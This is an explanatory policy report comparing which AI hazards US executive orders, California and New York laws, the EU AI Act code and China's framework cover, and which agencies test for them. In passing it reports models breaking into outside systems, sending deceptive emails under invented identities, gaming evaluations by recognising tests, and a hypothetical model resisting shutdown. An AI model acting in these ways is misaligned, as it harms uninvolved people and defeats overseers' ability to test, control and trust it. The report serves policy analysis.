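# Which hazards AI safety reviews cover, which they leave out, and why

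## Safety reviews, hazard domains and how a hazard can fall outside

An AI safety review is an assessment of an AI model for serious hazards, such as help with building weapons or breaking into computer systems. A government body, an outside contractor or the developer itself may carry it out, before or after the model's release. A review regime is the standing arrangement for such assessments, whether developers take part voluntarily or because the law requires it. Most of this activity is voluntary. In the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert survey of the field, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025. Such a framework is a developer's policy on which hazards it tracks, at what thresholds, and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. They add that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn such practices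 into law.

No regime covers every hazard, and two parts of one government can work from different lists. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. Its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives the focus of its testing as "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". (The longer name reflects a presidential order of September 2026 telling agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence"; CAISI is still the more familiar label.)

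President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Under the order, developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to outside partners. The only criterion for choosing these models is their "advanced cyber capabilities". The order does not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or loss of control, meaning an AI system that acts against its developer's or user's intentions in ways they cannot readily stop.

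So a model that was mediocre at hacking but outstanding at virology would not qualify under the order, though CAISI might still test it under a separate voluntary agreement. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, which Rosen and O'Brien compiled at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, their colleague Theo Bearman calls the cyber focus "understandable". Bearman still wants the designation to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) capabilities and a model's ability to speed up AI research autonomously, so that the government tracks those risks before they materialise.

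### What a review does

A review begins with a decision about which models qualify. Under the order, the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, makes this decision using a classified benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) and a classified threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official sets the standard and judges models against it, so no outsider can catch an error.

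Next, someone has to name the hazards to be reviewed. This is usually separate from deciding which models qualify, but the order combines the two. It selects models by their cyber capability and does not list what agencies may look for once they have a model. The government could therefore test a model that is strong at hacking for biological risk during the 30 days, but the order gives it no way to obtain a model that is weak at hacking.

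The next step is testing. Signature Science, a contractor that CAISI selected for chemical and biological work, describes a method in which threat experts play malicious actors. They check whether the model gives out, or can be tricked into giving out, information that could help someone harm people, livestock or crops. They also check whether the information is accurate, since inaccurate instructions may be of no use to an attacker. The aim is to measure uplift, which is how much the model improves a person's ability to cause harm compared with other available means, such as a search engine and a library. This requires a comparison because a model that recites textbook facts may score well on a quiz and still provide very little uplift.

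The reviewers compare the result with a threshold. The threshold may require action when tests show that a model is dangerous or, more strictly, whenever tests fail to show that it is safe. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices making biological weapons. Under the looser rule, the same test results might have led to no action.

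Finally, someone acts on the finding by adding safeguards, narrowing the release or stopping it. In June 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, then launched it broadly after official approval, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. This step can also happen without the earlier ones. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, temporarily off the market. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it was not based on any formal test or agreed threshold.

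### The main hazard domains

A hazard domain is a class of serious harm that a review can test for. The ones that recur are these:

- Cyberattack. During a security test in 2026, Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 gained internet access through a contractor's mistake, found a flaw in another company's service and broke in, as Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, recounts.
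- Biological weapons. A person with no laboratory training gets a model to correct the mistakes that would otherwise have stopped them growing a pathogen.
- Chemical weapons. A model suggests a way to make a nerve agent that avoids the ingredients suppliers watch for.
- Radiological and nuclear weapons. A model helps someone design a device that scatters radioactive material, or solve an engineering problem in a bomb.
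- Loss of control. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations by two models under test, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The models invented identities on the code-hosting site GitHub and sent deceptive emails.
- Harmful manipulation, the use of AI to change people's beliefs or behaviour at scale by deceptive or coercive means. An example would be a campaign that holds a million private conversations before an election, each fitted to the voter.
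- Automated AI research. A developer sets an unreleased model to building its successor, faster than its own staff can check the work.

These domains overlap more than a list suggests. Both the Meta case and the British one happened in cybersecurity tests, and both involved models acting against real targets that no one had meant them to touch. An official could classify either case as a cyberattack or as loss of control. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) quotes a voluntary commitment, signed by the heads of the largest US developers in September 2026, under which outside auditors would check that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This clause addresses loss of control but uses the language of cybersecurity. Counting the domains on a regime's list can therefore understate what the regime covers, and a regime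 that covers "cyber" may or may not cover a model that starts hacking without being told to.

### Five ways to fall outside

The simplest way for a hazard to fall outside a safety review is for nobody to name it. Executive Order 14409, for example, omits biological weapons. Omissions are hard to explain because drafters don't have to give a reason for them, and there is no clause to argue over.

An express exclusion, or carve-out, is different in that someone wrote it down, often with the reason. The *International AI Safety Report* is a survey, not a review regime, but its 2026 edition contains a clear example. The previous edition also covered bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. The new one leaves them out, says so in a footnote, and points to a United Nations scientific panel that considers such broader concerns. This was a deliberate division of labour. Some other omissions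 may have equally innocent causes that nobody recorded.

A safety review can also list a hazard and still miss it because no usable test for it exists. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release. The problem is worst for loss of control, because the test must measure how a model behaves when it takes the situation to be real. A review may therefore test for a listed hazard and record a pass that provides little information.

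Some reviews also leave out certain types of model. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so its developer cannot recall it. The framework that the White House drew up in August 2026 to carry out the June order excludes such models, according to people who described it to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The order itself contains no such exemption, and the government has not published the framework. Nolan points out that the excluded models include those that most worry Washington, the open releases of the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A voluntary American scheme probably would not have covered those models before release anyway. A model excluded from one regime may still be reviewed under another. CAISI, for example, assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, after its release.

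The last kind of gap depends on when or where a model is used. The order counts the 30 days back from a planned release, so the period never starts for a model that its developer doesn't intend to release. Joe O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy expects developers to keep some of their strongest models for internal use, partly because public release would be too risky and partly to speed up their own research. Unreleased models can still cause harm. When AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, one of the models involved was unreleased. A military exemption would create a similar gap, because officials would review a model for public release but not for military use.

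More than one of these gaps can apply to the same model. The American pre-release scheme does not cover an open-weight model that is highly capable in virology, both because its weights are open and because biology is not on the order's list. Adding biology to the list would remove only the second reason, so the model would still not be covered.

### Five explanations

Why do regimes cover what they cover? Five explanations recur, and each gives a different forecast of what a public review will include.

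| Explanation | Likely to be covered | Likely to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Agency responsibility | Hazards that an existing agency already owns | Hazards that are nobody's job, such as loss of control |
| Secrecy | Hazards that testers can study with open information | Hazards that need secret data, such as nuclear weapon design, which go to closed channels |
| Lobbying | Whatever costs developers little | Whatever costs them most, such as review of internal use |
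| Test quality | Hazards with clear, repeatable measurements | Hazards that are hard to measure, such as manipulation |
| Trigger events | The subject of the latest alarm | Hazards with no recent incident |

The agency explanation clearly fits the June order. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the order puts the Secretary of War, rather than a civilian standards agency, in charge of designating models, which makes the exercise a matter of national security and cyber defence. Legal powers also support the explanation. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the administration could not have made review compulsory without an existing statute or a new one from Congress, and existing statutes are administered by existing agencies. But the White House could instead have settled on cyber first and called in the cyber agencies for that reason. CAISI, whose remit already included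 biosecurity, was available, yet the order gives its parent agency only a consulting role.

Secrecy mainly explains where a hazard is reviewed. A hazard missing from every public list may be under close review in a classified setting, and an outsider cannot tell that from neglect. CAISI leads only unclassified evaluations, and nuclear weapons are not among the examples on its page, which is at least consistent with classified review of that hazard. However, not all of the secrecy is due to the data. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the order makes the benchmark classified but not the framework. The White House has still kept the framework private.

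Lobbying, the explanation people usually offer first, accounts for a gap in safety reviews only if industry won a concession on which hazards they cover. A leaked draft of the June order gave the government 90 days with a model, and the signed version gives 30. The commentary *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* describes this as the only major difference. If so, the late change eased the burden on developers without changing which hazards counted. Pressure can also add a hazard. The Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* welcomes a biosecurity provision in an earlier White House plan, and notes that the centre had urged the government to make CAISI prioritise biosecurity.

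Cyber is again the easy case for test quality, because a hacking test shows whether the model broke in. Researchers can't test a bioweapon that way, so they measure substitutes and disagree about what the results show. The word "demonstrable" in CAISI's remit suggests that measurability matters. But if it were a strict requirement, biosecurity would not be in the remit yet, because the methods for testing it are still unsettled. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to evaluating uplift.

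The timing supports trigger events as an explanation for what reviews cover. Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking ability in April 2026, and the order followed in June. The Center for American Progress says the model triggered it. The next alarm fits this explanation less well. By August several developers had disclosed that their agents had broken into other companies' systems, which is as much a loss-of-control problem as a cyber one. Yet according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), the framework finished that month was still a test of hacking. Language about models behaving as intended first appeared in the developers' September commitment. Perhaps alarms take a few months to affect reviews, or perhaps they change what companies promise sooner than what governments test.

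The June order alone doesn't show which of the five explanations is right, because it fits all of them. Cyber has powerful agencies behind it, a classified side, good tests and a recent scare, and covering one hazard costs developers less than covering four. Hazards on which the explanations disagree are more useful for choosing between them. Biological weapons have agencies and half-developed tests but no recent disaster. Loss of control has had incidents, but no agency is the obvious one to handle it and there is no reliable test for it.

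Several kinds of evidence bear on the question, but none of them establishes causes. Legal texts are the firmest evidence. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* likewise interprets the order as designating models by their cyber capabilities. But a legal text records what its drafters decided and seldom why. Agency mandates show which agencies could have done the work. Successive drafts show what changed but not who requested it. Lobbying records show what companies asked for, though they might have got it without asking. Dates show that an alarm came before a rule, but not that it caused the rule. Studies of test quality can show that a hazard was measurable, but not that officials cared. Developers' own frameworks are a useful comparison because companies have no agency boundaries to respect, but companies and governments read the same research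 and react to the same scares. There are also few regimes to compare, and part of the record is not public. In mid-October 2026, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the American framework covers among the things the public did not know.

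## What laws, orders and codes say they cover

Most official wording on which AI hazards count comes from six sources: two US executive orders, a California law, a New York law, the European Union's AI Act with its code of practice, and a Chinese governance framework. The same hazard can lead to a government test under one of these texts and only to a summary published by the developer under another. Executive Order 14409 is used to select models for government officials to examine. The two state laws require developers to assess their own models and publish summaries, but give no official the power to test a model. China's framework is only advisory.

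### The two American orders

President Biden's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (October 2023), usually known as Order 14110, covered more hazards than Order 14409 does. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and performs very well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks posing "a serious risk to security", the economy or public health. Its three examples were substantially lowering "the barrier of entry" to CBRN weapons for non-experts, enabling "powerful offensive cyber operations", and evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation".

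The definition introduced its examples with "such as by", so a model that posed some other serious danger could also qualify. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against dangerous use.

A separate part of Order 14110 required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual steps of arithmetic). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower, evidently because the drafters thought a small model could be dangerous in biology. Until NIST issued testing guidance, companies also had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, self-replication and a few related dangers. The order's guidelines for adversarial testing did not cover AI used as part of a national security system. President Trump revoked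 the order on 20 January 2025.

Section 3 of Order 14409, which is in force, sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model" by "advanced cyber capabilities" alone and disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The rest of the Federal Register text is also about cybersecurity. Section 2 directs agencies to harden federal networks, hire security specialists and set up a clearinghouse for software flaws. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

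The narrow criterion makes more sense as part of a cyber-defence order. After the government has examined the model, it goes to "trusted partners", chosen partly to "strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure". Section 2 mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of such models. Designation therefore both flags a dangerous model and identifies one that defenders would want early, so that they can find their own flaws before an attacker does. A model that was outstanding only at virology would not help them do that. Still, the drafters could have kept early access for cyber models and reviewed models for other hazards too, and the order does not record whether anyone suggested this.

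### What the August framework may cover

Press accounts of the voluntary framework that officials finished in August 2026 differ slightly from the order. According to Axios, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. A person familiar with the White House briefing told Nolan that neither state-of-the-art capabilities nor national security risks had a clear definition.

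The reported wording, "state-of-the-art", is a relative standard, whereas the order calls for a threshold on a benchmark. Suppose the NSA sets its hacking threshold in August, and a year later a company well behind the leaders releases a model that passes it. The model would be a covered frontier model under the order, but it might not be under the reported wording, because better models would exist by then. It could still do as much damage as a model that would have qualified a year earlier. Sources told Axios that many companies with less advanced systems would probably fall outside the framework.

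"National security risks" is harder to interpret. It may be a loose name for the hacking ability in the order, which would fit Stanciuc's description of the framework as a test of hacking. It may be an extra condition, so that a model has to meet the cyber threshold and also worry officials for some other reason. Or it may be broader than the order and include biological weapons, in which case the virology model that the order leaves out could be covered. The order doesn't rule this out, since the scheme is voluntary and officials can ask for whatever developers will agree to. Its opening section also refers to "new national security considerations" without limiting them to cyber.

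The Center for American Progress describes the covered models as those that match or exceed today's most advanced ones, but this is its own interpretation and doesn't mention any hazards. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished in September. Based on the public record, hacking is the only hazard the scheme clearly covers.

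According to press accounts, the developer's own employees would have limited access to the model during the review, and it would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. These precautions, which are not in the order, would affect internal use only while the government has the model. They don't oblige anyone to assess what the model might do inside the company. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, and by then staff may have been using them for months.

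### California's thresholds

The definition that matters most in American state law is in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A "catastrophic risk" is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use of one, will materially contribute to a very large loss. The loss must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, and it must arise from a single incident. The model must also be doing one of these things:

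- providing "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user"

The cyber clause covers only what a model does without meaningful human oversight, while the weapons clause covers help that a model gives to a person. If a criminal attacks a power grid and consults a model at every step, the attack probably falls outside the cyber clause because a human is supervising throughout, even if the damage runs to several billion dollars. Order 14409 instead selects models by their hacking ability, regardless of who directs them.

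SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Every developer of such a model must report critical safety incidents and publish some basic facts about the model, such as its release date and intended uses. "Large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also publish a frontier safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

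The law names the hazards but leaves developers to define the capability levels at which a model becomes dangerous. Two companies could set quite different thresholds for "expert-level assistance" with a pathogen and both comply, provided each published its threshold and kept to it.

The definition expressly excludes several things. It does not count information that the public can already get, in much the same form, from a source other than a foundation model. This writes a version of uplift into the law. A model that repeats a textbook creates no catastrophic risk by doing so, but a developer can't defend its model by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. The definition also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", which includes lawful military and intelligence uses, and harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute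 to the harm.

An invented incident shows how the thresholds work. An unsupervised AI agent breaks into a payments company and destroys its records, causing $980 million in property losses but hurting no one. The developer does not have to report this as a catastrophic risk that has materialised, because the losses must be more than $1 billion. If they were $1.02 billion, the developer would have to report the incident within 15 days of discovering it. A $4 billion fall in the value of the payments company's shares would not affect either result, because the law does not count lost equity as property damage. An incident with no property losses would also meet the threshold if it seriously injured more than 50 people.

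Developers must still report some incidents below these thresholds. They must report a loss of control of a model that causes "death or bodily injury", even to one person. They must also report a model that deceives them to subvert their monitoring, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A $980 million loss would also be strong evidence that a larger one was foreseeable, and because the definition covers risk as well as harm, a large developer would have to address that risk under its framework. But Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the 2026 hack by OpenAI's agents, and that the law's sponsor, Scott Wiener, calls this gap a mistake.

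The law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine which companies are covered. The department does not have to reconsider "catastrophic risk", so no one has a standing duty to check whether the law covers the right hazards. Legislators can still reopen that question. By early December 2026 the state's attorney general and a state senator had introduced a bill to slow AI development and manage its risks better, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

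### New York's law before and after amendment

New York's RAISE Act exists in two quite different versions. The version first passed, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined "critical harm" as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damages, through a CBRN weapon or through a model committing a serious crime with no meaningful human intervention. It did not treat loss of control as a separate harm, but it did require developers to test whether a model could "evade the control" of its developer or user in a way that made critical harm more likely.

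That version was tougher than California's law in other respects. It forbade large developers to deploy a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It also covered smaller models trained on the outputs of a larger one, a method called distillation, if the computing cost more than $5 million. Reportable safety incidents included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one had been hurt.

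Governor Hochul approved the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law (Davis Polk, *New York joins California*). She signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Its definition of catastrophic risk now matches California's almost word for word, including the exclusions (New York State Legislature, 2026, *Section 1420*).

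The amendment strengthened some parts of the act and weakened others. It lowered the casualty threshold from 100 or more people to more than 50 and named loss of control as a hazard. But it also removed the ban on deployment and the clause on distilled models. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now sets maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million.

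New York's act still differs from California's in a few ways. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, rather than 15 days. It exempts Empire AI, a research consortium, and accredited universities in the state when they do academic research. From 2028, the office that administers the act must publish an annual report with any updates it recommends, which could include new hazards. The New York Senate's version of the amendment, *S. 8828*, also lets the office consider further reporting requirements. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it is not yet in force as of early December 2026.

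Illinois also has a law, which starts in 2027 according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the other two as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

California and New York now name the same hazards, but New York copied its list largely from California. Their agreement therefore does not show that two legislatures independently reached the same view of which hazards matter.

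### The EU's act and code

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, instead describes the danger in general terms, as "systemic risk", and leaves the detailed list to a code of practice. Systemic risk means large-scale harm to such things as public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, arising from the capabilities of the most powerful general-purpose models. The act presumes a model is powerful enough to qualify if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the California and New York figure. The European Commission can also designate models below that line. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine providers for breaching them.

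The code followed in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter names four risks that companies signing it must always assess:

- CBRN: a model makes it much easier for malicious actors to cause such attacks, or makes the attacks much worse.
- Loss of control: people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".
- Cyber offence: a model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example on critical infrastructure.
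- Harmful manipulation: a model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

These are a minimum, because signatories must also look for other systemic risks. Unlike California's law, the code sets no threshold for deaths or damage. It lists models that autonomously create or improve AI systems as a possible source of loss of control. The definitions in the American orders and state laws don't mention this kind of automated AI research.

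Signing the code is voluntary, but the act still requires a company that doesn't sign to show in some other way that it manages systemic risk. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Companies outside the code are bound by the act's broader definition of systemic risk, and the code's four named risks are strong guidance about what the Commission expects.

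The act's best-known exemption covers AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Because of the word "exclusively", a company that sells one general-purpose model to both the public and a defence ministry still has duties for the public product, though the ministry's own military system is exempt. The act also exempts models developed and used only for scientific research.

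It is less clear whether the rules cover internal use. The act's duties fall on companies that place a model on the EU market. Its preamble relaxes the rules for purely internal processes, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The code has signatories assess risks during development as well as after release. The rules therefore cover a model that a company uses internally before selling it in the EU, but may not cover one that it never intends to sell there.

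### China's framework

China's national standards committee for cybersecurity published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025. The framework is guidance, with no penalties and no computing threshold. Its long list of risks ranges from flaws in the models to effects on employment and society. The list includes the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, the use of AI in cyberattacks or to sway public opinion, and the possibility of AI escaping human control.

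The framework's list of risks is as broad as the EU code's, but the framework has no equivalent of the code's duty to assess each named risk before a model goes on the market. China's compulsory reviews come from other rules, particularly its 2023 measures on generative AI. These mainly concern content, and they require a security assessment for services offered to the public that could shape opinion or mobilise people. It is easy to list many risks in a document that obliges nobody to act, so the Chinese list is weak evidence that officials review models for all of them.

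### The instruments compared

In the table, "yes" means that the text names the hazard as a reason to select, assess or manage a model, not that anyone has carried out a test.

| | Order 14110 | Order 14409 | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code | China's Framework 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Revoked January 2025 | In force, with voluntary participation | SB 53 in force; RAISE Act from 1 January 2027 | Act's duties apply; code voluntary | Guidance |
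| Models | At least tens of billions of parameters, with dangerous abilities | Above a classified cyber threshold | Over 10²⁶ training operations | Presumed over 10²⁵ training operations | No numerical threshold |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Nuclear |
| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes | Only without meaningful human oversight | Yes, if large-scale | Yes |
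| Loss of control | Yes, through deception or obfuscation | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | Not among the examples | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Cyberattack is the only hazard in every column of the table, and harmful manipulation has the fewest entries. Order 14409 has the narrowest list, while every other text names several hazards. It is also the only current American text that arranges for the federal government itself to examine a model before release.

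### One model with four dangerous traits

Suppose the RAISE Act has taken effect and a large American developer trains a closed model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The model is very good at finding software flaws, and it gives expert help to someone trying to grow a pathogen. While the developer's engineers are using it internally, it resists being shut down. After its release in America and Europe, a political operative uses it to manipulate voters.

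Order 14409 covers a model's ability to find software flaws if the model passes the classified threshold. Order 14110 would have covered it too, since its cyber example mentioned automated discovery of vulnerabilities. The EU code covers it if the ability could support large-scale attacks. California and New York law require the developer to consider whether the model might carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and cause harm above the laws' thresholds, so the ability to find flaws is not enough by itself.

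Order 14409 doesn't cover the pathogen help. The state laws do, as long as the information isn't already public and the foreseeable harm is large enough, which it easily could be for a contagious pathogen. The EU code also covers it, as did Order 14110. In the United States, the developer therefore has to assess this danger, but Order 14409 gives federal officials no basis for asking to see the model because of it.

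Order 14409 does not mention resistance to shutdown. The state laws cover it, because they include evading the developer's control and require large developers to manage the risks of internal use. If a model openly refused to stop but caused no injury or damage, the developer would have to address this in its risk assessment, and the state would receive a confidential summary. The developer would not have to file an incident report, because the laws require one only for injury, deception or a catastrophic loss, such as property damage above $1 billion. Order 14110's example also depended on deception or obfuscation, so open resistance would have qualified only through the looser "such as by" wording. The EU code's definition fits best, since it refers directly to shutting a model down. China's framework names the hazard but imposes no duty.

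Only the EU's rules clearly cover voter manipulation and back that with a binding duty. The code names it, and a separate provision of the AI Act has banned certain harmful manipulative techniques since February 2025. The California and New York laws don't list swinging an election among the kinds of conduct they cover, and it doesn't meet their thresholds of 50 people injured or $1 billion in property damage. Order 14110 mentioned disinformation in its introduction but not in the definition used to select models. China's framework includes swaying public opinion, but only as guidance.

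### Counting hazards across many texts

Researchers also compare hazards across much larger collections of documents, such as AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has used language models to sort AGORA's documents by the types of risk they address, which makes it practical to cover hundreds of texts. The results can reveal hazards that hardly any government mentions.

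AGORA is less useful for finding out what a regime reviews, because a document can mention a hazard without covering it. Its entry for Order 14110 is tagged with nine risk factors and 22 governance strategies, which a second editor has yet to check. The order's introduction alone mentions fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation and the displacement of workers, but its definition of a dual-use foundation model gave only three examples of dangerous abilities. A count would also treat the California and New York definitions as two separate entries, and would give China's advisory list the same weight as a legal duty. Someone has to read the operative clauses to make these distinctions.

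Even the operative clauses don't show how strictly regulators will enforce them. California's act sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, but only for large developers, so smaller frontier developers have duties under the act but face no civil penalty. For any company large enough to be liable, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. The EU's maximum for these models is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Breaking the EU's rules could therefore cost a company far more, but only if regulators find violations and act on them.

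Money and staff also matter. New York's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, six weeks before the RAISE Act takes effect, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The act charges large developers for its administration. California's SB 53 has no such levy, and much depends on how the state's agencies carry it out. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that the agencies' choices will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

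## Which government bodies are responsible for which hazards

If reviews cover hazards because an agency is responsible for them, a list of agencies' duties should predict which hazards reviews cover. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually called NSM-25, made such a list public. It divided the testing of AI models among US agencies by hazard. President Biden issued it in October 2024, and President Trump rescinded it on 5 June 2026, three days after he signed Order 14409.

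### The American division of work

NSM-25 made the AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, the government's main contact with AI developers. The institute was to lead voluntary, unclassified testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks and for "system autonomy". The memorandum explicitly excluded nuclear risk from the institute's work and gave it to the Department of Energy. The department was to act mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons.

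The memorandum gave firmer orders for nuclear and hacking tests than for classified biological and chemical tests. The NNSA and the NSA each had 120 days to work on rapid testing, the NNSA for nuclear and radiological risks and the NSA for classified tests of hacking ability. The Energy Department also had to finish a first evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of the NNSA receiving it. For classified biological and chemical testing, the memorandum asked only for a "roadmap" within 210 days, written jointly by Energy, Homeland Security and the institute, and later a pilot project at Energy. It did not include the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the public health agencies, in writing the roadmap.

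Trump's replacement for NSM-25, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), covers the AI that military and intelligence agencies buy and use. It directs them to keep their systems controllable and to write standard test methods, but its public text doesn't make anyone responsible for hazards in commercial models. It isn't addressed to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department houses CAISI. In a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House justified the repeal by saying that NSM-25 "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates". That complaint has little to do with which agency tests for which hazards. The new memorandum also called for a classified annex by early September, which may contain new assignments.

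In practice the agencies seem to have kept much of their old work. The Department of Energy's undated page *AI* still describes the NNSA as leading the government's tests of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk, and says the department helps coordinate assessments of chemical and biological threats. The NNSA's responsibility for nuclear weapons rests on statutes, which a president can't repeal by memorandum, but its job of testing AI models had a much weaker legal basis.

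CAISI's duties had changed a year earlier, in June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute and complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The renamed centre kept cyber, biological and chemical risks, and gained the tasks of assessing foreign AI systems and resisting foreign regulation that the department thought burdensome. Its published examples of risks no longer included system autonomy, although NSM-25 was still formally in force and assigned that risk to the institute. The examples follow the words "such as", so CAISI may still test for autonomy, but nobody outside the centre can hold it to doing so.

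CAISI gets access to models through agreements with their developers. On 5 May 2026 it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, and MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that CAISI has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, under the May terms CAISI can test models before and after release, in classified settings if necessary, and developers may supply versions with their safeguards reduced or removed. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

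Under the same agreements, evaluators from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). The institute set it up in November 2024 with members from the defence, energy, homeland security and health departments. Its founding announcement listed nuclear, radiological, chemical, biological and cyber risks, along with critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. TRAINS is therefore the most visible way an NNSA physicist could examine a commercial model, though the developer must consent.

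CAISI has a broad remit, but its small size and unsettled leadership mean it can be formally responsible for a hazard and still do little about it. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. A director appointed in April 2026 lasted a few days, the next lasted a few months, and the head of NIST is now filling in. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

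### The agencies behind Order 14409

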